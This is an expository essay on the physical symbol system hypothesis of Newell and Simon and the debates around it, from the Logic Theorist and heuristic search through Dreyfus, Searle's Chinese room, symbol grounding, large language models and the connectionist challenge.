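# The physical symbol system hypothesis and the debate over whether intelligence needs symbols

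## What Newell and Simon claimed, and on what evidence

The physical symbol system hypothesis, in Newell and Simon's original wording, is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". A physical symbol system is a machine that builds, stores and changes structures made of symbols. These symbols can stand for objects and for the machine's own processes. A computer running a suitable program is one example, and if the hypothesis is right, so is a human being.

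Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, both of Carnegie-Mellon University in Pittsburgh, had worked together since the mid-1950s on some of the first artificial intelligence programs and on the psychology of problem solving. In October 1975 they received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and gave a lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, which was published in March 1976. They described computer science as a more or less experimental field, in which every new machine and every new program is an experiment. They presented the physical symbol system hypothesis as their first example of what the field had learned from such experiments.

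Newell and Simon classed the hypothesis as a law of qualitative structure, their term for a short, general statement about what the things in a field are made of, with the details left for later. One example is the cell doctrine in biology, which holds that the cell is the basic building block of every living organism. The doctrine specifies almost nothing about the inside of a cell, and biologists filled that in afterwards. Newell and Simon also cited plate tectonics and the germ theory of disease, though the germ theory is a less close match because many diseases are not caused by germs. As they pointed out, the theory is still just as important, because doctors can use it to decide what kind of cause to look for, even if they don't always find one. Their own hypothesis, as they worded it, allows no exceptions, so a single generally intelligent system without symbols would make it false.

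### The definitions, on a small example

In this account, symbols are physical patterns. An expression, or symbol structure, consists of several symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. The system also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

Two further notions connect the symbols to the world and to the machine's behaviour. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or act in ways that depend on it. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process when given the expression. An expression therefore stands for something by giving the system access to it, and the definition does not mention understanding or experience.

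A linked list shows how this works. Suppose a computer runs a greenhouse. Each cell of its memory holds a symbol together with the address of the next cell, and the list that starts at cell 10 reads OPEN VENT. OPEN designates a routine that runs a motor. VENT designates a vent in the roof, because the machine can get at the vent by way of the symbol. When the machine follows the address from cell 10 to cell 11 and runs the routine on the vent, it interprets the expression. Then the owner installs a second vent, and the list has to read OPEN LEFT VENT. The machine writes LEFT into an unused cell, say 57, and changes one address:

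| Cell | Symbol | Next cell, before | Next cell, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | OPEN | 11 | 57 |
| 57 | LEFT (new) | – | 11 |
| 11 | VENT | end of list | end of list |

Newell and Simon added five conditions, which they had time to mention only briefly.

1. A symbol may designate any expression whatsoever. The greenhouse computer can use the symbol JOB for the list at cell 10 today and for a table of temperatures tomorrow. This freedom belongs to single symbols only: what OPEN LEFT VENT designates depends on its parts and their order.
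2. For every process of which the machine is capable, some expression designates it. The routine that spliced LEFT into the list has a name too, so other lists can call on it.
3. The machine can build any expression at all and can change an existing one however it likes. Splicing in LEFT was one such change.
4. Expressions are stable. The list stays as it is until some process changes or deletes it.
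5. The number of expressions that the system can hold is essentially unbounded. (Any real memory fills up in the end, hence, presumably, the "essentially".)

None of this was new to their audience, as Newell and Simon acknowledged. Every general-purpose computer comes close to meeting the definition, and a machine running LISP, the list-processing language that John McCarthy created in 1959–60, comes closer still. In their account, designation took the longest to develop. Logicians from Frege to Whitehead and Russell had reduced reasoning to manipulating meaningless tokens by rules. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a machine could run from a written description, and the computers of the later 1940s kept their programs in the same memory as their data. But the contents of memory became patterns that referred to something only with list processing, in 1956. Colleagues kept asking Newell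 and Simon where the data were, meaning the bits that the symbols ultimately pointed to, and found it odd that there were only symbols designating other symbol structures.

### Two claims in one sentence

Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" meant action with the scope of human action. In any real situation, the system can act in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

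These definitions make both claims harder to refute than they look. An unintelligent payroll computer is a physical symbol system, which is consistent with sufficiency because nobody has organized the computer to act intelligently. A failed program is also weak evidence against sufficiency, because a better organization might have succeeded. An intelligent system that appears to have no symbols does not yet count against necessity, because the claim concerns what analysis would find in it. Both claims are about intelligent behaviour, so a critic who grants that a machine could act intelligently but denies that it would have a mind has not contradicted the hypothesis as stated.

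Newell and Simon insisted that the hypothesis was an empirical claim and "could indeed be false". They knew of no way to derive the link between symbols and intelligence by logic alone. They acknowledged that some people had concluded, on philosophical or scientific grounds, that the hypothesis was wrong. They replied that in science one could attack or defend it only with evidence about the natural world.

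In *Physical Symbol Systems*, a paper for the first conference on cognitive science, Newell (1980) also treated as a hypothesis the assumption that symbols, as the theory defines them, include the symbols people use every day. If they do, humans are physical symbol systems, and that, for Newell, is how mind enters the physical universe. Port, in *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, a handout that excerpts the paper for students, remarks that Newell here almost defines the position the philosopher John Searle labelled "strong AI" and attacked in 1980.

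### Programs as evidence for sufficiency

The evidence for the sufficiency claim was a growing number of working programs. Researchers picked a task that seemed to require intelligence and tried to write a program that could do it, much as early followers of Pasteur picked a disease and looked for its germ.

The best-known early case is the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw in 1955–56 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. One of these theorems is (p ⊃ ~p) ⊃ ~p, which says that a statement that implies its own falsehood is false. The program could substitute ~p for p in the axiom (p ∨ p) ⊃ p, where ∨ means "or", to get (~p ∨ ~p) ⊃ ~p. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so ~p ∨ ~p can be rewritten as p ⊃ ~p, which gives the theorem. When no such substitution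 worked, the program worked backwards. To prove q, it looked for a known theorem of the form "p implies q" and then tried to prove p. It could also chain two implications, proving "p implies r" from "p implies q" and "q implies r".

Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, retell the program's history and test part of it. In the first version, Simon's wife and children and some graduate students acted out the program's components by hand. A later version produced the first machine proof in August 1956, on a computer at the RAND Corporation, and went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. For one theorem it found a shorter proof than the published one, which delighted Russell. Moews also got the 1956 listing to run, which most likely no machine had ever done. After he repaired several faults, including a substitution routine that looped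 forever, it proved 40 of the 52. In both the old and new tests, the program could use every earlier theorem in the book, whether or not it had managed to prove it. With those allowances, the old result holds up, in that a few hundred instructions for manipulating symbols were enough to find proofs in elementary logic.

But elementary logic is one narrow task, and the claim concerns general intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to build a more general program with the General Problem Solver, which followed in about 1957. They separated the methods for solving problems from the facts about any particular kind of problem. The program's central technique, means-ends analysis, was to compare the present situation with the goal, find a difference between them, and choose an action that tends to reduce differences of that sort. By 1975 Newell and Simon could point to scores of other programs,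 perhaps hundreds, for games, scheduling, language, vision and speech. Chess programs had gone from just playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs.

Newell and Simon acknowledged that few programs worked at a professional standard, and named Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, by Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg, as perhaps the best-known exceptions. They also acknowledged that programs that had to see, hear or move about in real space were nowhere near human ability. They attributed the pace of progress mainly to modest resources and wrote that if the hypothesis had limits, these had not yet become apparent. That was a fair description of the field in 1975, but using it as an argument means extrapolating from many separate tasks, each with its own hand-built program, to a single system that could cope with any of them.

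### Human thought as evidence for necessity

Successful programs could not establish the necessity claim, however many there were, because each shows one way to be intelligent without ruling out others. For evidence on this claim, Newell and Simon turned to humans, the one system everybody accepts as generally intelligent. If human thinking turned out to be the work of a physical symbol system, that would at least be what the necessity claim predicts.

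Newell and Simon had people think aloud while they solved a problem, studied the transcripts for the steps each person took, and wrote a program that went through similar steps. Many of the basic mechanisms of the General Problem Solver came from such transcripts, so the program served as evidence both as a machine that solved problems and as a model of how people solve them. By the mid-1970s symbol-processing models dominated the psychology of problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory.

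This evidence gives some support to the necessity claim, but limited support. A program that matches a person's steps shows that symbol processing could produce them, but not that only symbol processing could. The tasks and the method also favour the hypothesis. People solving a logic exercise are working with written symbols, and a method that relies on what they can put into words will tend to pick up the part of thought most like language. The evidence also comes only from humans, although the claim covers "any" intelligent system.

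Newell and Simon partly filled this gap with what they called negative evidence, the absence of any specific rival theory. They considered behaviorism, which explains conduct through learned links between stimulus and response, and Gestalt theory, which explains it through the mind's tendency to grasp wholes. They argued that neither school had shown that its mechanisms could account for intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and that neither had stated its theory nearly as precisely as a program. They thought both theories were so vague that one could easily restate them in terms of information processing. This argument held only while there was no specific rival, and in the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, offered one.

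### Search, and a misjudgement about chess

The hypothesis does not explain how a symbol system manages to be intelligent. Newell and Simon addressed this in the same lecture with the Heuristic Search Hypothesis. They proposed that symbol systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. In their view, having a problem means having a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and intelligence lies in making the generator produce good candidates early.

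Newell and Simon illustrated this with the equation AX + B = CX + D. Put in numbers, say 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. The test is whether both sides come out equal. A stupid generator would try 0, then 1, then 2, and would hit on 4 soon enough here, but it might run for ever if the answer were a fraction. A better one compares the equation with the form that a solution must have, "X = some number", and removes what does not belong:

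- There is an unwanted 2X on the right. Subtract it from both sides: 3X + 3 = 15.
- There is an unwanted 3 on the left. Subtract it from both sides: 3X = 12.
- There is an unwanted factor of 3 on the left. Divide both sides by it: X = 4.

Each step changes the previous expression in a way that cannot alter the solution, and the remaining difference from the goal determines which step comes next. This is means-ends analysis again, and here the search never branches.

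Most problems are harder. If every position offers B choices and the search goes D steps deep, the number of lines to examine grows as B to the power D. With 30 legal moves in a chess position, looking six moves ahead (three for each player) means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, lines. Newell and Simon noted that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, and credited this to stored knowledge of many patterns on the board. They concluded that a program should be selective as well. They wrote that nothing in theory ruled out good chess by brute-force search, but that experience had made it look much less promising than it once did. They counted this among the important findings of research on chess programs.

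In chess, however, the sheer volume of search mattered far more than Newell and Simon had expected. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips. Its designers had also built in a good deal of chess knowledge and made it look deeper along critical lines, so it did not rely on brute force alone. The result is evidence against Newell and Simon's view of how a machine would have to play, but not against their main hypothesis, because Deep Blue was also a symbol system.

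### What counts as a symbol

How much the hypothesis claims depends on how broadly one uses the word "symbol". This starts to matter with neural networks, where the question is whether the numbers that flow through them are symbols. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit combines the numbers that reach it and passes on a result, and training adjusts the strengths until the network does its task well. A large language model is a very big neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

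On what can be called the broad reading, any digital signal counts as a symbol. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing Physical Symbol Systems*, objected that this makes the sufficiency claim almost trivial. Physical symbol systems are universal computers, able to carry out any computation that can be specified, so only someone who doubts that intelligence is computable could deny that they suffice. The necessity claim becomes nearly as trivial, since every brain carries signals. The hypothesis then amounts only to the claim that intelligence can be computed.

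On the narrow reading, thinking itself works on structured, designating symbols like those in the greenhouse example, which makes the hypothesis a claim about architecture. The lecture supports this reading, since Newell and Simon wrote there that they were going far beyond the familiar argument about universal machines and making "a specific architectural assertion". A computer can simulate a neural network, but that does not show that the network itself thinks in symbols.

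Simon's later writing is harder to classify. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defended the hypothesis against researchers who denied that symbols are central to everyday behaviour, and argued that the activation of a neuron can be a symbol just as readily as a tiny magnetic field can. They still required a symbol to designate something, and they accepted that one might prefer to describe events lasting a few thousandths of a second in terms of neurons. But they also counted ALVINN, a neural network that Pomerleau had trained to steer a vehicle, as a physical symbol system, which led Touretzky and Pomerleau to complain that they had "burst the seams" of the hypothesis. The complaint seems right, because if a steering network with nothing like a list inside it is a physical symbol system, it is hard to say what discovery could count against the necessity claim. On the narrow reading,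 a generally intelligent network in which analysis found no such structures would refute the necessity claim and leave the sufficiency claim unaffected.

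## Dreyfus and Searle: the objections from skill and from meaning

Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, both philosophers at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known objections to the hypothesis. Dreyfus argued that people get through everyday life using skills that nobody could write down as symbols and rules. Searle argued that a machine could handle symbols perfectly without understanding any of them.

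Dreyfus began his attack ten years before the Turing lecture. As Brey (2001) recounts, the RAND Corporation recruited him, through his brother Stuart, to assess its artificial intelligence programme, which Newell and Simon headed. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described a field that kept having early successes and then stalling. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program that he, Newell and Shaw had written, in 35 moves. (In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from MIT, beat Dreyfus himself.)

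The lasting part of the report is its explanation of why the programs stalled. Dreyfus developed this explanation in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In 1988, he and Stuart Dreyfus used it to criticize the physical symbol system hypothesis by name in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*.

### Rules, relevance and skill

In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks for a standard for judging whether any action is pious. Dreyfus pointed out that such a standard is useful only to someone who can tell when it applies. He cited Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence at MIT, who conceded that defining a procedure as a set of rules leaves "some person or agent" to interpret them. One can add a rule for applying the first rule, but someone has to apply that one too.

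In a lecture at the University of Houston, Dreyfus (1998) gave the example of a program with the rule that people who already have one of something don't want another as a present. The rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, so the programmer lists these as exceptions. But the exceptions need their own exceptions, because a child may have too many marbles, or the cookie may be gigantic.

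Dreyfus knew that a computer can escape this regress. At the lowest level its circuits carry out instructions, and they need no further rule to do so. The greenhouse computer runs the routine that OPEN designates without checking whether OPEN applies. This helps only if someone has already described the situation in elements that mean the same thing in every context, and Dreyfus doubted that everyday situations break down into such elements. He and his brother borrowed an example from Wittgenstein, who argued that it makes no sense to ask for the simple parts of a chair without saying why one wants to know.

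This raises the problem of relevance. Almost any fact could matter to the choice of a present, such as that kites break, that the boy has a sister, or that the shop accepts returns, but hardly any of them matter in a given case. People seem to see which facts matter without considering and rejecting the rest. A program that works from a list of facts has to find the relevant ones, but relevance depends on context, which the program must also work out from the facts. Minsky once thought that common sense might require about 100,000 facts. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, he later called artificial intelligence one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

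The Dreyfus brothers thought that common sense might not consist of facts at all. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years learns to tell typical cases apart and to respond to them in typical ways. They called this ability know-how, a grasp of what to do in a vast number of special cases. On their account, neither the child nor an adult has a theory of liquids, even an unconscious one. They thought that experts in any field also rely on know-how, responding to a situation by seeing it as similar to earlier ones rather than by following rules as a beginner does.

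This last step is the weakest, because it relies on how skilled action feels to the person doing it. People speak grammatically without noticing any rules, yet many linguists think they are following rules. Newell and Simon's evidence had a similar weakness, since they relied on what people said aloud while solving problems, and neither kind of report can settle what goes on below awareness.

### Does a store of 50,000 patterns answer Dreyfus?

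For a long time, few people on the symbolic side answered this argument. Seymour Papert of MIT devoted a chapter of his rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, to matters such as whether Simon had hidden his difficulties. In a history of the field that the Dreyfus brothers quote, Newell wrote that the replies had "simply not engaged" the central objection, that one cannot break the context of human action into discrete elements.

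The Turing lecture contains the beginnings of an answer, at least about expertise. Newell and Simon attributed chess masters' skill more to stored patterns than to search. They estimated that master-level play takes about 50,000 patterns, each with information about what to do when it appears on the board. On this view, an expert's intuition is recognition, and a symbol system could do the same with a large table of rules of the form "if the board contains this pattern, consider that move." They added that experience with such systems was still extremely limited.

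The estimate fits much of what Dreyfus said about experts. *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes an informal test in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The Dreyfus brothers took this as a sign that he was not working out his moves. But looking up patterns is also quick, so Newell and Simon could have expected the same result.

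Still, the answer works for chess because the board has 64 squares and six kinds of piece, the aim never changes, and nothing off the board matters. The elements of the 50,000 patterns are there from the start. Dreyfus asked where the elements come from when the task is to choose a present or calm a neighbour, and a count of chess patterns does not answer that. The count also does not show how a master stores the patterns, which could be lists of symbols or connection strengths in a network of neurons.

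Douglas Lenat made the most determined attempt to supply the missing background by hand. His Cyc project began in 1984 and employed people to write common-sense knowledge in a logical language. After almost four decades it held tens of millions of statements, but it never came near a person's common sense. Dreyfus would have predicted roughly this result, although a defender can always say that the list was still too short or badly organized.

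### Neural networks and robots

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that major progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity "must await computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only model was the human brain. He was wrong about the hardware, since today's neural networks run on digital machines. But by 1988 he and his brother saw simulated networks as a serious alternative, and thought these networks might prove that one can act intelligently in the world without having a theory of it.

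Dreyfus and Dreyfus were not confident that this would happen. They wrote that neural networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail", and they worried about how networks would generalize. Someone who has seen 1, 2, 4 may continue with 8, by doubling, or with 7, by adding one more each time. Both continuations fit the examples, and people agree on which is natural only because they share a sense of what is reasonable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that a network would need human needs and emotions and a humanlike body to share that sense. Large language models have none of these, as far as anyone can show, yet they generalize sensibly across a wide range of everyday subjects. The requirement therefore looks too strong, at least for subjects people have written about.

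Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, turned the objection into an approach to building robots. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he proposed a rival "physical grounding hypothesis", which held that building an intelligent system requires grounding its representations in the physical world by connecting it to that world through sensors and motors. His six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground without a map or central plan, using 57 simple control units that linked its sensors to its legs and to one another. Brooks argued that a robot rarely needs an internal model, because the world is its own best model and the robot can always look again. Genghis showed that a machine can move about without structured symbols, but walking is far from action with human scope, so the robot is not a counterexample to the necessity claim.

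### The Chinese room

Searle's objection differs because it would stand even if every program worked perfectly. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out, because Schank had given it general information about restaurants.

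Searle accepted such programs as research tools but objected to what he called strong AI, the view that the machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions. They also give him rules, in English, for matching the characters by shape and handing certain characters back. They call what he hands back the answers. Eventually the rules are so good, and Searle so practised, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program. Searle concluded that running a program can never by itself produce understanding, because a program supplies only syntax (rules about shapes) and no semantics (meaning).

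According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still would not understand Chinese, so neither would the system.

That inference is open to doubt. When a laptop runs a program that imitates an old games console, the imitated console is entirely inside the laptop, yet it can run out of memory while the laptop has plenty to spare. In the same way, something that Searle carries out in his head might have a property that he lacks. This does not show that anything in him understands Chinese, and Searle complained that his opponents just assumed that something did. He added that if taking in and giving out information were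 enough for understanding, his stomach would count as understanding something too.

The "robot reply" is to put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle noted that this gives up the idea that thinking is only symbol manipulation, since it adds causal relations with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese characters now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

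Searle gave a similar answer to the suggestion that a program might simulate the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could do the same with water pipes and valves, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. For Searle, understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, and anything else that understands must have equivalent powers. His argument applies to any program, so it does not favor neural networks over symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies its wider target as functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, not the material that plays the role.

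### Action and understanding

The Chinese room does not refute the sufficiency claim, because the hypothesis concerns only intelligent action. Searle even grants such action from the outset by stipulating that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers. His remark that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet does not apply to intelligent action, because the correct answers and chess moves a program produces are real ones.

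Searle's Chinese room is an argument against two claims that go further than the physical symbol system hypothesis. He cited Newell as holding that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system, and Newell and Simon as claiming that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as humans.

The two sides also mean different things when they say that a symbol stands for something. For Newell and Simon, the system must be able to use the symbol to get at the object. The Chinese character for "hamburger" fails this test in the original room, because Searle's answers depend on the text of the story and he cannot use the character to get at an actual hamburger. It can pass in the robot, where the camera picks up a hamburger, a character goes in, another comes out, and the arm reaches for the food. Searle would say that nothing has changed, because nobody in the robot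 knows what the character means. Newell and Simon's definition requires only the right causal connections, but Searle wanted intentionality, the directedness of a belief or wish at its object, and he thought that no such connections would guarantee it.

### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad gave Searle's worry a more practical form. He considered someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each entry leads only to more Chinese characters. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be difficult, though codebreakers have managed something like it with ancient scripts because they already had a language and knew the world. Harnad thought learning it as a first language this way would be impossible, and this case is much closer to the position of a machine that has only symbols. The symbol grounding problem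 is how such symbols could mean anything to the machine itself, and not just to the people who read its output.

The usual answer was to connect the symbols to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this left out most of what a theory of thought has to explain, which is how a system picks out the objects its symbols refer to. He proposed a system that starts from the senses. It would keep analogue copies of what its sensors receive, and a neural network would learn from these the features that reliably distinguish, say, horses from everything else. Those features would connect the name "horse" to horses. Once "stripes" was connected to stripes in the same way, the system could combine the two symbols to define "zebra" as "horse & stripes", and could in principle recognize a zebra the first time it saw one.

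Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, a robot that planned its movements with logic, answered the grounding objection in a 2007 paper, *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis: Status and Prospects*. He wrote that it is wrong to claim the hypothesis leaves out grounding, because designation, which is part of the definition, already connects symbols to objects. He was right about the definition, since Newell and Simon require that symbols give the system access to objects, while Harnad requires only that one can interpret the symbols systematically. But this does not solve Harnad's problem, because the definition requires the connection without explaining how an engineer could make it.

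Nilsson also considered the objection that intelligence needs non-symbolic processing, such as the handling of raw images. He largely accepted it and predicted that human-level systems would combine both kinds of processing, all running on computers. Newell and Simon had suggested something similar in 1975, when they attributed part of the human advantage in perception to special parallel machinery in the eye and ear. This is a concession on the narrow reading of the hypothesis, because structured symbols are not sufficient by themselves if a system also needs a large non-symbolic part to perceive.

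### Language models and borrowed grounding

Large language models come close to Harnad's learner with the dictionary, because they learn mostly from text. By his argument their words should mean nothing to them, yet they use those words well. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that the models get round the grounding problem without solving it. People who wrote that Paris is the capital of France had some link to Paris, through visits, maps or other people's testimony. A model learns from the patterns in their writing. The paper's formal diagram has an arrow for experience from people to the world, but no such arrow on the route through the model. The model inherits the results of human grounding but cannot check them. Floridi and his co-authors also use this to explain why models produce confident falsehoods.

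Floridi and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including Mollo and Millière's suggestion that training on human feedback could give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. They reply that any such tracking is second-hand. They argue that much the same is true of models that process images, and even of robots, because these work on digital representations and do not experience the world.

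The argument is convincing for a model that has only text, but less so for a robot. Human eyes also send the brain only signals, so delivering data does not by itself prevent a camera from grounding a symbol. If what is missing is experience, this is Searle's objection again. Newell and Simon's test is easier to pass. A language model that ran the greenhouse through software and could open the left vent when told to would have an expression that designates the vent, wherever it had learned the word.

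### Which half each objection reaches

On the narrow reading of the hypothesis, Dreyfus's argument challenges both the necessity claim and the sufficiency claim. If people cope with everyday life without structured symbols, the necessity claim is false, because people are generally intelligent. If nobody can put the background of everyday life into symbols, the sufficiency claim is false. His case against sufficiency is better supported, by the long failure to write down common sense, though such failures are never conclusive. He does not dispute the hypothesis on the broad reading, since he was willing to let a digital computer simulate a neural network.

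Brooks and Harnad object only to the claim that symbols are sufficient for intelligence, and only when the symbols lack a working connection to the world. Harnad's hybrid still uses symbols to combine ideas, so it does not challenge the claim that symbols are necessary. Searle's argument does not refute either claim.

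## The connectionist challenge: whether networks can think without symbols

Newell and Simon based their case that intelligence needs symbols partly on the lack of a specific rival theory. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues offered one in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes on working models of perception, memory and language. Their approach, connectionism, explains thought using networks of simple units, with knowledge stored in the strengths of the connections between them. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) conservatively dates the approach to the 1940s. But the new models ran on computers, and researchers could compare their output with human data in detail.

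Connectionism challenged only the hypothesis's claim that intelligence requires a symbol system, since a network that does a task well does not show that a symbol system couldn't do it too.

### A past tense without a rule

One of the most influential models dealt with the past tense of English verbs. Young children often start with a few correct past tenses, such as *came* and *went*. Later they say *comed* and *goed*, and if an experimenter teaches them an invented verb, *rick*, they say *ricked*. Eventually the irregular forms return. Many researchers took the middle stage as strong evidence that children have learned a rule, "add -ed", because they seldom hear anyone say *goed*.

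Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), built a network that goes through similar stages but contains no such rule. It has 460 input units for the sound of the verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Each unit stands for a sequence of three sound features. Every input unit connects to every output unit, and all 211,600 connections start with strength zero. When a verb switches on some of the input units, each output unit adds up the strengths of its connections from those units. A higher total makes the output unit more likely to switch on. The program then compares the result with the correct past tense. It strengthens an output unit's connections from the active input units by a fixed amount if the output unit is off and should be on, and weakens them if it is on and should be off.

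Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. The network immediately began to favour wrong forms like *goed* over the correct ones for the original irregular verbs, because hundreds of verbs were now strengthening the connections that add a final *d* or *t*. This lasted about twenty rounds. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. On 86 verbs it had not been trained on, it got over 90 percent of the sound features right, and it produced *wept* from *weep* and *clung* from *cling*.

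Rumelhart and McClelland compared this with a honeycomb. A rule describes the honeycomb's regular pattern, but the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, and the wax doesn't contain the rule.

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), admired the model's precision but found eight faults in it. The model was tested on 86 new verbs, 72 of them regular, and got 20 of the regular ones seriously wrong. It had no clear answer for *jump* or *pump*, and it produced *membled* instead of *mailed*. It could also learn to reverse every word, turning *pit* into *tip*, as easily as it could learn to copy words, although no human language has such a rule. The child-like dip in its performance came from the training schedule. The share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20 to 80 percent exactly when the errors began, whereas in the children whose records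 Pinker and Prince checked, the share stayed close to 50 percent.

The argument over verbs went on for decades. McClelland and Patterson pointed out that a rule for any verb stem should appear suddenly and ignore the verb's sound and meaning, but children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and both sound and meaning affect how people use it. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won, though they thought research on language had absorbed the model's main ideas. Several of the model's faults are specific to this small network and its crude way of coding sounds. The model still weakened the evidence that intelligence needs symbols, because it showed that behaviour which fits a rule, even down to some of the mistakes, need not come from a stored rule.

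### Dogs chase cats

Verb endings are a narrow skill. In the same year as Pinker and Prince, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a much more general argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They accepted that networks represent things but denied that these representations have parts that affect what the network does next.

A symbol system can infer "the vent is open" from "the vent is open and the heater is on" by dropping everything from "and" onwards. The same rule works for every expression of that form, because the longer expression contains the shorter one. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, one unit stands for the whole conjunction, another stands for its first half, and training has linked the two. A researcher may label the first unit with a sentence, but the unit itself has no parts, and the link doesn't help the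 network make the same kind of inference from a different conjunction.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's older argument was from productivity, the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of new sentences. They argued that a finite mind can do this only by building sentences out of reusable parts. Rumelhart and McClelland had doubted that people have this unlimited ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory, and that people easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts one clause inside another. People also do better with more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they know more than they can use unaided. But nobody can observe an unlimited ability, so Fodor and Pylyshyn rested their case on another argument, whose evidence is easier to check.

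Systematicity is the fact that a mind able to think one thought can also think its rearrangements. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Someone who had learned English by memorizing a huge phrase book might understand only one of them, because each phrase would be a separate item. In a symbol system, the two sentences have the same parts in different positions, so the ability to handle one normally brings the ability to handle the other. A network can be wired to handle both or only one, so Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism doesn't explain why human minds are always systematic.

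Brian McLaughlin sets out the resulting dilemma in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, they lack an adequate theory of the mind, but if they explain it by building a network that implements a symbol system, they have not offered an alternative to symbols.

Both outcomes fit Newell and Simon's hypothesis, since a network that implements a symbol system would turn out, when analyzed, to be a symbol system. If the argument is sound, it supports the claim that intelligence requires symbols better than anything in the Turing lecture does, because it gives a reason why nothing else would work.

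The argument has two weak points. First, symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer could easily write a LISP program that accepts "dogs chase cats" and rejects "cats chase dogs". Something besides the use of symbols, such as evolution or learning, has to explain why human minds are systematic, and it might make networks systematic too. Second, the argument assumes that connectionists do without structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that many connectionists were already trying to build such representations into networks. By 1994 there were quite a few candidates, although according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

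### Variables and seven-month-old infants

Pinker and Prince had traced many of the past-tense model's errors to its lack of a variable that stands for "any stem, whatever it sounds like". The psychologist Gary Marcus made this the centre of his case against networks without symbols. Marcus (2001) argued in *The Algebraic Mind* that much of thought consists of operations on variables, which work on any value, including values the thinker has never met.

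His simplest example is copying. Suppose a researcher trains a network with four input units and four output units to repeat binary numbers that end in 0, such as 0110 and 1010, and then tests it on 1111. People who have seen the same examples usually answer 1111, but the network answers 1110. This happens because the learning procedure changes only the connections from active input units. The last input unit was never active during training, so its connections did not change, while the last output unit learned always to stay off. The network learned what to do with each digit separately instead of learning a general rule to repeat its input.

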